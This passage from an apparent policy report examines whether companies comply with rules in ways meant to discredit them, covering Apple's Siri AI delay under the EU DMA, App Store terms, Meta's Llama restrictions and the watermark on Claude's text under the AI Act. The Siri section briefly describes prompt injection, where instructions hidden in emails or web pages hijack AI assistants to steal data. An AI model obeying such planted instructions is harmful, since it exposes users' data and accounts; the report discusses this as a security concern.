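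Apple blamed the law in this case. It said in its announcement that the DMA brought unavoidable new threats to users' privacy and security, and presented its own safeguards as a way to limit them. The warnings had some basis, since installing software without Apple's usual checks carries some risk. In *Delay, depress, destroy* (2024), EDRi called the terms malicious compliance, but described this as a way to protect profits at users' expense. EDRi also accused technology companies of trying to destroy the public image of EU law, but only when discussing some of their lawsuits.

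In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500m under the Digital Markets Act for restricting what developers could tell users about other offers. Apple appealed, the law stayed in force, and in June Apple announced new terms for developers.

Apple's reasoning is much clearer in the American case, because the court obtained the company's internal documents. Under its 2024 terms, Apple let US developers link to their own payment pages but charged up to 27 per cent on anything a user bought within seven days of following the link. A developer that also paid a card processor would usually save nothing. Apple also restricted where the link could appear and how it could look. By May 2024, only 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use such links.

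On 30 April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for wilfully violating her order. The documents showed that staff had estimated how much revenue Apple would lose under different designs and chosen those that would discourage people from leaving. One employee, discussing the warning screen's wording, wrote that "external website" "sounds scary, so execs will love it". Tim Cook, the chief executive, asked that the warning say Apple's privacy and security promises would no longer apply. Phil Schiller, who oversaw the App Store, had argued against charging a commission on these purchases, but Cook sided with the finance team.

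The judge also found that a finance executive had lied under oath about how Apple set its fee. She barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases outside the app and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a complete ban on commission went too far.

This is the best proof in any of the four cases that a company deliberately made compliance unpleasant, but the motive it proves is not the one that defines strategic compliance. Apple wanted users to give up and pay inside the app, where it would collect its commission. It used the warnings to make users distrust the outside website, and nothing in them encouraged users to resent the judge. Users who stayed within Apple's own system met no friction, just as visitors who accept cookies get past a consent banner quickly. Public annoyance would also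 have been of little use to Apple, because users cannot vote to repeal a court order.

The American documents do not prove what Apple intended in Europe, though the company designed both sets of terms at about the same time and had the same income to protect. Politicians can amend the DMA, unlike a court order, so Apple could have welcomed European users' irritation as a side effect.

### How the four cases compare

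Only Facebook in Australia clearly won a change in the law, and it acted before the bill had passed, when lawmakers could still give way without repealing anything. New York and the American court responded to later resistance with tighter rules. These four cases fit the earlier argument that a company loses less by making a threat before enactment than by imposing a burden afterwards, but they are too few to establish a pattern, and Canada may yet become an exception.

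| Case | Strength of the evidence about intent | Motive it best supports | Outcome for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Australia | Strong that it wanted to change the bill; disputed that it meant to block public services | A weaker law | Parliament softened the bill |
| Meta, Canada | Weak: no internal documents | Avoiding payments | In force, with an exemption for Meta reportedly under discussion |
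| Delivery apps, New York and Seattle | Moderate: a concession in court and public messages blaming the law | Protecting orders and income; possibly a weaker law in Seattle | Both pay laws survived; New York added a tipping rule |
| Apple, EU and United States | Strong in the United States: internal documents and a contempt ruling; indirect in the EU | Keeping its commission | The DMA survived and the Commission fined Apple; the US court tightened its order, then lost part of it on appeal |

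## Are AI features being withheld from Europeans to put pressure on EU law?

Apple has kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The law very probably did cause the delay, because Apple offers Siri AI to people in the EU on devices the law does not cover. But Apple may be protecting its users, protecting its own assistant from competition, or hoping disappointed customers will help it get the law changed.

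### What Apple announced

On 8 June 2026, at its annual developers' conference, Apple presented Siri AI as an entirely new version of Siri. It included writing tools, a new iPhone camera mode and an app for returning to old conversations. The same day, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple said EU users would get none of this with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27, its next iPhone and iPad software. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, blamed regulators' "refusal to engage constructively" and said there was no timeline.

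The delay also affected the Apple Watch, because Siri AI works there only with a paired iPhone that has it. People in the EU could see iPhone owners elsewhere using an assistant they could not have, but they did not lose a function they already had, whereas Canadians did when Meta blocked news.

### What would Apple have to share?

The dispute is about the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) of the DMA. According to the European Commission, a gatekeeper must give other companies access to the same operating system features that its own services use.

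To find a flight time in someone's email, text it to her sister and order a taxi, Siri AI would have to read her messages, send new ones and operate another company's app. If Apple gives Siri AI those abilities on iPhones in the EU, it must also offer them to ChatGPT or any other assistant she prefers.

Apple says this is dangerous. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, and an AI assistant that reads the text may follow them. Apple points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and permanently alter files. An assistant that can also send messages and make purchases could do more damage. Siri AI faces the same kind of attack, but Apple can build protections into its own assistant and cannot guarantee that other companies' assistants are safe.

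The risk is real, but the DMA accounts for it. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, as long as it can justify them. So Apple and the Commission are arguing about which safeguards are acceptable, although Apple says the regulators' "extreme interpretation" would require it to open iPhones without essential protections.

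Apple proposed a safeguard called the Trusted System Agent, software that would stand between a rival assistant and the user's data and apps. Rival AI models could carry out a user's requests but would not keep the data, according to trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026). Apple says Siri AI works in a similar way, so that even Apple cannot see the user's information. The Commission refused Apple's request to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months.

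### Was it a transition plan or an exemption?

On 9 June, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that nothing in the DMA stopped the company from launching new products (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution, and that granting it would have denied other AI assistants an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users.

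Regnier, the spokesman, also used the privacy argument against Apple. He said Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met essential EU standards on privacy and security, according to the transcript in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same request, which Apple sees as a transition and the Commission as an exemption. Under it, Siri AI would have had abilities for up to 18 months that its rivals lacked or had only in part. The DMA has no general grace period for new products. The Commission can suspend a duty that threatens a gatekeeper's economic viability in the EU, or grant an exemption on grounds of public health or public security, but neither option obviously fits a new assistant.

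However, the Commission has accepted gradual change before. In March 2025 it gave Apple staged deadlines for opening iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. But Apple was already selling those features. An 18-month head start for a new AI assistant might matter more, because people who get used to one assistant may not try another.

Outsiders can't tell which side was being unreasonable. Gadget Hacks pointed out in June that the public did not know what the Trusted System Agent would technically do or why the Commission had rejected it. The Commission rejected an offer that was good for users if the agent would have given rivals the same abilities as Siri AI with better protection. But if it would have made rival assistants slower or less capable, Apple was asking to keep a permanent advantage, which was a bigger problem than the 18 months.

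### What has happened since June?

The two sides soon became more polite, but they have not announced an agreement. On 30 June Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*).

In October Apple announced HomeView, a display for controlling home devices, and said it would not sell it in the EU because Siri AI was unavailable on iPhones there. Apple also said it was "working constructively with the EU", a much friendlier phrase than Federighi's in June. Charlton noted in *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union* (2026) that Apple still gave no timeline. HomeView went on sale on 13 November for $299 in the United States and in six other countries, including the UK, according to Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?*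 (2026).

mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) passed on a German journalist's remark, based on conversations at an Apple event, that the outlook for Siri AI in the EU was better than Apple's public wording suggested. The site guessed that it would arrive there in spring 2027.

In December John Ternus, who had succeeded Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive in September, said in Berlin that Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone, but in a way that preserved privacy and security. According to trend.at, Siri AI was still missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple had said in the summer that the Commission had not taken up its proposal for rival assistants, but that the offer still stood.

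### Why can Europeans use Siri AI on a Mac?

The DMA's interoperability duty applies only to operating systems the Commission has designated. For Apple, these are iOS and iPadOS (European Commission, *Apple specification proceedings*). Apple said from the start that EU users would get Siri AI on its computers with macOS 27 and on its Vision Pro headset with visionOS 27.

| Apple product | Is its operating system designated? | Siri AI in the EU, December 2026 |
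|---|---|---|
| iPhone (iOS) | Yes | No |
| iPad (iPadOS) | Yes | No |
| Mac (macOS) | No | Yes |
| Vision Pro (visionOS) | No | Yes |
| Apple Watch (watchOS) | No | No, because it needs an iPhone with Siri AI |
| HomeView | No | Apple does not sell it there |

Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones in the EU but not from Macs, which is unusually good evidence of its reason. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Siri AI on both devices, so neither law explains the difference. The interoperability duty does, because it applies to the iPhone but not the Mac.

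The comparison also counts against the theory that Siri AI wasn't ready. mobiFlip called the DMA a pretext and suspected that Apple had not finished the product. Siri AI did not yet work in many languages, including German, so many Europeans would have had to wait anyway. But unfinished software does not explain why an English speaker in Dublin can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone, while someone in Belfast, outside the EU, can use it on both.

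Chen (2026) reported in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that Apple also held Siri AI back in China. The DMA does not apply there, but China has its own approval process for generative AI. A regional delay alone therefore does not show that Apple is campaigning against a law.

The comparison reveals much less about motive, because at least three motives would have produced the same pattern:

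- If Apple is worried about security, it can release Siri AI on Macs because the DMA does not make it give rivals the same access there.
- If Apple wants to protect Siri AI from competition, it can release it on Macs for exactly the same reason.
- If Apple wants users to resent the DMA, it still has no reason to hold back the Mac version, because it could not credibly blame the DMA for that.

Apple's security explanation is weakened by its policy on Macs, where it accepts some of the access that it calls dangerous on phones. Mac apps can already read files and control other programs with the user's permission. Apple could fairly reply that Macs have always been more open and that far more people carry private information on a phone, but those differences make the danger a matter of degree.

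The last two rows of the table show how Apple's design choices enlarged the effect of the law. A Mac can run Siri AI in the EU without an iPhone that has it, but a watch cannot. HomeView does not work at all without Siri AI. Olma (2026) wrote in *Welcome Apple HomeView* that Apple's software architecture amounted to a sales ban on its own hardware. There may be good technical reasons for tying these products to the iPhone, but the DMA did not require it.

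### Apple's earlier delays

Apple has delayed AI features in the EU before. In June 2024 it postponed Apple Intelligence, its first large package of AI features, saying that the interoperability rules could force it to compromise privacy and security, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe*. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence* notes that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, criticised the decision. She took it as an admission that Apple wanted to offer AI only where it did not have to allow competition. Apple Intelligence came to Macs in the EU that autumn and to iPhones and iPads the following spring.

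In September 2025 Apple held back live translation on AirPods in the EU. According to Fortune (2025), Apple said the DMA required it to make certain features work with other companies' products before releasing them, and that this took a lot of engineering work. The feature reached the EU about three months later.

That same month, in its response to the Commission's first review of the DMA, Apple (2025) recommended replacing the law with a more suitable one. If the EU kept the DMA, Apple wanted an independent agency to enforce it instead of the Commission. It also wanted that agency to involve the EU's data protection and cybersecurity bodies in decisions that affected privacy or security.

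Apple openly wants to be rid of the DMA and uses delayed features as an argument against it. But it ended both earlier delays while the law was still in force. This suggests that it was at least partly waiting for engineering or legal work to finish, although it might also have ended the delays because it had tried to put pressure on the EU and failed.

### Meta's Llama models

Meta has also withheld AI from the EU, but it blamed a different law, the GDPR. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models there because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Multimodal models can handle images as well as text, and outside developers can download and adapt Llama. Meta was particularly concerned about whether it could train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. It still planned to release the models in the UK, which has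 almost the same data protection law, because it found British regulators more predictable.

Meta then wrote the restriction into its Llama 3.2 licence, which gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with these models, so the restriction mainly affected developers and researchers, and few ordinary users would have noticed it.

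In September 2024 Meta joined other companies and researchers in an open letter warning that inconsistent regulation could cost Europe the benefits of open and multimodal AI. The letter shows that Meta used the delay politically, but it does not prove that Meta withheld the models for that purpose, since a company that truly feared a GDPR case would also have had reason to withhold them and sign the letter.

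### Whom did people blame?

There appears to be no published survey on whom Europeans blame for the missing Siri AI. There is only commentary, mostly from people who follow Apple or EU regulation closely and are unlikely to be typical iPhone owners.

Several European technology writers blamed Apple. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the unusually sharp press release more remarkable than the delay, and thought Apple was trying to control the story from the beginning. *Opinie* (2026), in iCreate, a Dutch magazine for Apple users, called Apple's "blockade" of the EU a risky gamble. Olma was more sympathetic, at least about HomeView, and preferred no product to one with many functions removed.

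Critics of the DMA saw the delay as evidence that the law harms consumers. Markeviciute (2026), writing for EU Tech Loop with Euronews, said the delay had turned the DMA "from a Brussels bubble debate into a consumer issue" and asked what measurable benefits the law had brought. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, called the delay the most serious harm the DMA had done to consumers so far, according to a Euractiv report cited by Gadget Hacks.

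In the layoffs experiment described earlier, readers tended to accept whatever explanation they got, but nobody contradicted it. The Commission contradicted Apple within a day, which may have kept some users from blaming the law, though many iPhone owners probably heard only one side.

### Does the case meet the five conditions?

Apple's conduct formally complies with the DMA. The law does not oblige Apple to launch an assistant, and its anti-circumvention clause probably does not cover a feature the company has never offered on EU iPhones. But as with Meta in Canada, Apple has avoided the duty instead of carrying it out. Users can see that the feature is missing, and Apple blames the DMA in a headline that begins "Due to DMA".

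It is less clear whether Apple could have avoided the burden. Apple could have launched Siri AI with equal access for rivals, added the safeguards it thought necessary and defended them under Article 6(7), but it would have risked a large fine if the Commission had disagreed. Apple could also have released a smaller version. The website mobiFlip suggested leaving out some extras, as it says Google does with its assistant, Gemini. The app for returning to old conversations, for example, resembles what rival chatbots already offer in ordinary iPhone apps, so it would probably have given competitors little new to ask for. Apple withheld that app too, which is the best sign that part of the burden was avoidable, unless the app is of little use without the rest of Siri AI.

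There is no direct evidence that AI features are being withheld from Europeans to put pressure on EU law. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, suspects the company is counting on frustrated customers to put pressure on the Commission. Apple has not confirmed this. Its request for repeal and its angry statement in June make the suspicion plausible. Its softer tone since October fits less well, unless Apple had already got what it wanted from the talks.

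Competition could explain the decision without any such plan. Apple has to share these abilities once its own assistant uses them, so withholding Siri AI lets it keep them from rivals on EU iPhones. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Commission thinks Apple wants to launch its own assistant before allowing effective competition. But Apple is also giving up HomeView sales, and competitors can advertise what its phones lack. It might accept those losses to protect its position, to protect users or to change the law. No court has obtained the internal documents that could show which reason mattered most, as one did in the American App Store case.

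### What does this mean for AI safety rules?

The DMA is a competition law, not an AI safety law. In this dispute, Apple is asking for tighter control over what AI assistants can do, while the Commission wants it to give more assistants access. The case is therefore not an example of a company resisting a safety rule.

The incentives also differ. Apple keeps something valuable from its competitors by withholding Siri AI, whereas an AI developer that withheld a product over a labelling rule would gain no such advantage and would lose European customers to any rivals that stayed.

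A company's explanation would still be hard to check under the AI Act. If a developer delayed a model in the EU and blamed the Act's risk assessments, only the developer and the regulator might know whether a safe and lawful version had been ready. Outsiders would also lack the comparison between devices that was useful here, because the Act does not exempt a chatbot used on a Mac. They would have to compare the EU with places such as the UK, where more than one law differs. A safety regulator could at least explain quickly which parts of the delay the law had not required, as the Commission did on 9 June. To be convincing, it would need to publish more about the rejected proposals than either side has published about those for Siri AI.

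## Was the watermark on Claude's text a case of strategic compliance?

The watermark was probably not a case of strategic compliance, because nothing public suggests that Anthropic wanted its users to turn against the law. In August 2026 the company announced that new Claude models would leave an invisible statistical mark in the text they write, which it said was to comply with the AI Act. It marked more text than the Act required, and in more countries, and some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest. But caution and engineering convenience can explain most of the company's choices.

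The watermark case is a better test than Siri AI of how companies respond to AI safety rules. Article 50 is meant to keep people from being deceived by AI, and Anthropic complied with it instead of withholding a product.

### What does Article 50(2) require?

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark what their systems generate or manipulate, so that machines can detect it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

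The law firm Paul Weiss notes an exemption for systems that help with routine editing or leave what the user put in largely unchanged. The exemption applies only to the extent that a system does such work, so a chatbot is exempt when it corrects the commas in a letter but covered when it writes one from scratch.

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, exclude AI-generated translations, source code, short outputs such as captions, and standard editing that doesn't change the meaning. Another firm, William Fry, thinks the exclusion for code probably covers comments inside it but not separate documentation, and warns that the boundary is uncertain.

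Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, distinguish what signatories must do from what they are merely encouraged to do. The main provisions for ordinary text are:

- Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 150 English words.
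- A watermark is enough on its own, because plain text cannot carry the signed metadata that the code also requires for images and many files.
- Companies that make AI models are encouraged to build the watermark into the model, so that businesses using the model don't have to add their own.
- Signatories must offer a free detector, but may restrict the one for text to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable.

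The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Fines can reach €15m or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* promises signatories more predictable enforcement, so a cautious company has good reason to sign.

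### How does the watermark work?

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each partly at random, based on how likely each possible token is. For example, after "The weather today was cold and", either "grey" or "overcast" would do. A watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words to settle the choice, in place of the usual random number. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a text contains more of the choices favoured by the key than chance would produce. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes its method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The general approach goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI.

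The watermark is hard to detect in short texts, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an ordinary word has a 50 per cent chance of matching the key, and a word that Claude chose freely has a 60 per cent chance. A text of 1,000 freely chosen words would then contain about 600 matches instead of 500, which would almost never happen by luck. A text of 40 such words would contain about 24 instead of 20, which would happen by luck more than one time in ten.

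Suppose someone gives Claude a 1,000-word essay and asks it to correct the grammar. Claude changes ten words and copies the other 990. It has no real choice about the words it copies, so the key has almost no effect on them. The essay would have about 501 matches instead of 500, and no detector could reliably tell the difference. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the mark is as strong as in text it wrote itself.

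### How much did Anthropic mark?

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026 and built the watermark into its models. According to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark therefore appears in its own apps, in products other businesses build with Claude, and in the versions of Claude sold by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By November Anthropic had also added it to several models released before August. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that users see no label and cannot turn the mark off.

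The mark also applies worldwide. Anthropic explained that "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region" and said it would keep evaluating other approaches.

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, found this hard to believe. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he points out that websites often restrict features by country, though imperfectly. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka was also puzzled, because a company can add this kind of watermark as the model writes, without training a separate model for Europe.

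Someone replied to Raschka that Anthropic cannot know where a text will end up. A consultant in Boston might use Claude to write a report for a client in Berlin, and a check on the consultant's location would miss the European reader. If the Act covers that report, marking everything is the safest way to comply. If it covers only text that Claude generates for people in the EU, a location check would identify most of it. Anthropic did not say whether it had this problem in mind.

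To leave exempt text unmarked, Anthropic would need software that decided, before each reply, whether the user wanted light editing or new writing. Many requests mix the two, such as "fix the grammar and give it a stronger ending". Anthropic could face a fine if the software wrongly left a text unmarked, but marking an exempt text is not an offence. The lawyers in the chatbot example had the same reason to attach the notice to every reply.

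Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law, defends Anthropic on this point in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026). Edwards notes that the Act neither requires nor forbids a mark on lightly edited text. Edwards adds that a law that allowed marks only on text written entirely by AI would be almost useless, since its purpose is to warn people that AI may have generated or manipulated what they are reading.

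Building the watermark into the model also helps some of Anthropic's customers. Barnes & Thornburg notes that a business that puts Claude inside its own branded product may count as a provider under the Act and would then have its own marking duty. The business can meet that duty more easily if the text already carries a mark.

### How did users react?

The first reports were about people who use Claude to polish their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned on 12 August that press officers who used Claude to clean up or translate a press release might stamp it with an AI signature. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out a day later that the watermark flagged proofread text exempted by the Act, while a publisher could run an article written entirely by AI without a visible label. (The duty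 to label published text has an exception for articles that a human has reviewed and taken responsibility for.)

In the explanation it published on 14 August, Anthropic said that proofreading might leave too little of the mark to detect. This answers much of the complaint about proofreading but not the one about translation. If a Portuguese scientist wrote a paper and had Claude translate it into English, a detector would probably find a strong mark, although the ideas and the original text were the scientist's own. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

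On the same day, Business Insider reported that dozens of people had posted on X that they were cancelling Claude because of the watermark. Its reporters spoke to four of them, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). One had been paying at least $100 a month. These users worried less about text quality than about clients, employers or institutions that restrict AI use.

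Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations since the announcement. It gave no figures, and it made the statement within days of the first reports, so the statement is weak evidence about later cancellations. Gizmodo doubted that the posts showed a wider trend, because people often announce on X that they are leaving an AI company, and some of those cancelling also cited an unrelated news story.

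Some complaints deserve more sympathy than others. Some users admitted they wanted to pass off AI-generated work as human to clients or teachers, which is the sort of deception the rule is supposed to make harder. Masnick has no sympathy for them but worries about people who use AI in reasonable ways. A watermark shows only that someone used AI, not how they used it, and many people are hostile to any use. Edwards reports similar fears among small businesses and fiction writers.

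These fears have some basis. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cited evidence to Politico that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Edwards worries that online platforms may one day treat a watermark as a sign that a text is deceptive. But a British parliamentary briefing earlier in 2026 found that no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark.

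### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Some critics argued that any interference with a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, Uuk reports. She said the drafters had discussed this with major providers and set the 200-token threshold accordingly. Dino Pedreschi, who helped lead the same working group, agreed, as did a Commission spokesperson.

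All three were defending rules that they or their employer had helped to create, but other evidence supports them. When Google DeepMind used the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic, it found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic, which summarises both results, says its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. These tests measured general quality, so they might have missed a small effect on writing where every word matters, such as poetry.

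If the writing is no worse, the main cost to users is the risk that someone will hold the mark against them.

### What did OpenAI and Google do?

OpenAI had reason to expect that a text watermark would reduce use of ChatGPT. Almost 30 per cent of the ChatGPT users it surveyed in 2023 said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024. People often say they will leave a service and then stay, but losing even a fraction of that number would be serious. The loss should be smaller when a law makes rivals mark their text too.

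On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a much narrower approach than Anthropic's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. For business customers anywhere in the world who use its models through the API, which lets outside software connect to them, the watermark would be off by default, but they could turn it on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

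| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text from its own apps | Marked worldwide | Marked for eligible users in the EU |
| Text from the API | Marked on supported models | Marked only if the customer turns it on |
| Who can use the text detector | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Detection rates | None in its August explanation | About 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 |

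OpenAI's detection rates are for passages about psychology, with the detector set to wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unmarked texts. Detection fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words were changed, so a user who heavily revises a draft from ChatGPT will often remove the watermark without trying to. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing.

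Google had marked text from its Gemini assistant since 2024, before the duty existed. Edwards finds it strange that Google faced no similar backlash. One possible reason is that far fewer people heard about Google's watermark, since it is invisible and no new legal duty had drawn attention to it. If so, the anger at Anthropic came more from the announcement than from what the watermark did to the text.

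It is less clear what Google has done to meet the new duty. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Google uses SynthID in Gemini, and Subscription Insider says it does so across supported AI content. Masnick says only that Google "appears" to have been doing something similar. None of these accounts establishes whether Google marks text for all its business customers or treats Europeans differently. Anthropic says other major developers have signed the code but doesn't name them. Google's case shows that a company can mark text without a revolt, but it is not a reliable example of how to comply with Article 50(2).

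### Why can't the public check for the marks?

When the transition period ended on 2 December, most people still had no way to check whether a text carried one of these marks. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reported for EUobserver that large technology companies were struggling to provide such checks. Aaronson, whose proposal helped start this line of research, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

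The code generally requires a public detector when the public may see the content, but for now it lets companies restrict detectors for text because the results can mislead people. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and to businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI decides on applications case by case and says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

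That reason is plausible. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a university that tested 10,000 essays written without ChatGPT would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Restricting the detector also gives some protection to users who fear accusations, because an angry reader cannot test a novelist's latest chapter. By December neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given the general public a text detector, although Masnick wrote in August that people hostile to AI had been "handed a detector". Writers already face accusations based on commercial AI detectors, which look for typical AI phrasing and don't need the companies' keys.

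The restriction has a political drawback, though. Ordinary users have heard about the risks of a watermark, but they can't use it to check whether a suspicious article came from Claude. People are more likely to resent a rule that does nothing for them, so a company that wanted to discredit the rule might welcome the restriction. But the code allows the restriction for reasons of accuracy, so its use is not evidence of such a plan.

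Developers have also released tools that they say remove watermarks from text. Edwards considers such tools inevitable and does not think they put Anthropic in breach of the Act.

### Which of the five conditions did Anthropic meet?

Anthropic very probably meets the condition of formal compliance. It signed a code that the Commission has accepted as adequate, and it marks at least as much text as the code requires. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on its method.

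The downside is visible only in an unusual sense, because nobody can see the watermark and users learned about it from Anthropic, the press and each other. Those who cancelled had clearly noticed a downside, but most users may never think about the mark unless someone accuses them of using AI.

Part of the burden was probably avoidable. The best evidence is OpenAI's plan, which shows that a large company can limit the watermark to one region, at least in its own apps. But the alternative also has to be equally lawful, and nobody has confirmed that OpenAI's plan is. Its EU rollout does not mark the report that the Boston consultant sends to Berlin, and its API lets each customer decide whether to mark text. Anthropic also had less time, because it had promised to mark any model it launched from 2 August, two months before OpenAI announced its plan. Anthropic's explanation will be less convincing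 if the company still marks text worldwide after a regulator accepts a regional approach.

Anthropic could also have left translations unmarked, if its software could recognise translation requests reliably. Translations are the clearest case of Anthropic marking more than the law requires, because they carry the full mark and the guidelines exclude them from the requirement. Marking proofread text also goes beyond the law, but it usually has little effect on the user.

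Anthropic attributed the watermark to the law, which was mostly accurate. It also said openly that it applied the watermark worldwide because of its own technical limits, not because of the EU. But it did not tell users that the law exempts translations and light editing. Someone in Ohio who had a letter translated could easily have concluded from the explanation that the EU required the mark. Anthropic therefore partly meets the condition of blaming the rule, because it left out the exemption, though it made no false claim like the chatbot's "required by law".

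There is no public evidence of a hostile aim. Masnick raises the possibility of malicious compliance but thinks the truth is "a bit more complex than that", because edited text is difficult to separate from generated text and often carries too little of the watermark to detect. Edwards sees a good-faith effort to comply in a way that is reasonably effective and commercially practical, and describes Anthropic's choice as over-protective and risk-averse. In this report's terms, Edwards is describing over-compliance from caution.

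Anthropic's public statements also support that reading. Anthropic told users that the watermark did not affect quality, speed or price and could not identify them, whereas a company that wanted users to hate the rule would have stressed the harm it did. Neither Anthropic's August explanation nor its help page criticised the Act or asked for changes to it. Apple, by contrast, named the DMA in its headline and had already asked the EU to replace it, and DoorDash told customers in Seattle that they were paying a "regulatory response fee".

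The watermark would also have been a poor way to pressure the EU. Claude users outside the EU who dislike the watermark can switch to ChatGPT, which doesn't watermark its text by default. They also can't vote for EU lawmakers, although the Canadian news dispute suggests that pressure from the American government can matter.

None of this proves what Anthropic's executives were thinking, and no internal documents that might show it have come out. But anyone who claims there was a hidden plan would have to explain why the company worked to calm the users it was supposedly trying to anger.

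The watermark may still have hurt the law's reputation. There appears to be no survey of whom users blamed, and the early signs are mixed. Users who cancelled punished Anthropic, and critics on Reddit accused the company of doing more than the Act required. Masnick thought their anger was "aimed at the wrong target" and blamed the Act, which he considers a response to a deepfake threat that never really materialised.

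## How can a regulator tell sabotage from caution or real cost?

A regulator usually can't tell sabotage from caution or real cost by looking only at a company's conduct, because a company that wants to discredit a rule may act just as a frightened, technically limited or confused one would. Internal documents can reveal the difference, but regulators have only patchy legal access to them. In most cases, regulators would do better to ask whether the company could have spared its users the burden, which they can often establish without knowing its motive.

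### Four explanations for the same conduct

New EU rules on political advertising came into force in October 2025. They required companies to disclose how much each campaign spent, whom it targeted and what data it used. Google and Meta responded by banning political adverts in the EU altogether. Ašmane and McNamee call this reaction "petulant", but at least four explanations fit it:

- Intent to discredit: the companies may have wanted campaigners to lose a useful service and blame the law. Google also deleted its archive of past political adverts in the EU, which ending new ones does not seem to have required.
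- Fear of fines: a company that sells no political adverts is less likely to break the rules on them.
- Engineering limits: Meta told a committee of the European Parliament that complying was exceptionally difficult. Ašmane and McNamee suspect that it cannot separate sensitive personal data from the other data it uses to target adverts.
- A badly drafted rule: Meta also said that the definition of a political advert was too ambiguous to enforce consistently.

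Several of these explanations could be true at once, and AI developers could offer them too. A fine under the AI Act could exceed €9bn for Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). New York's governor acknowledged poor drafting when she signed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, in December 2025. She warned that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (DWT, 2026). The state amended the law three months later.

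### What can the regulator test?

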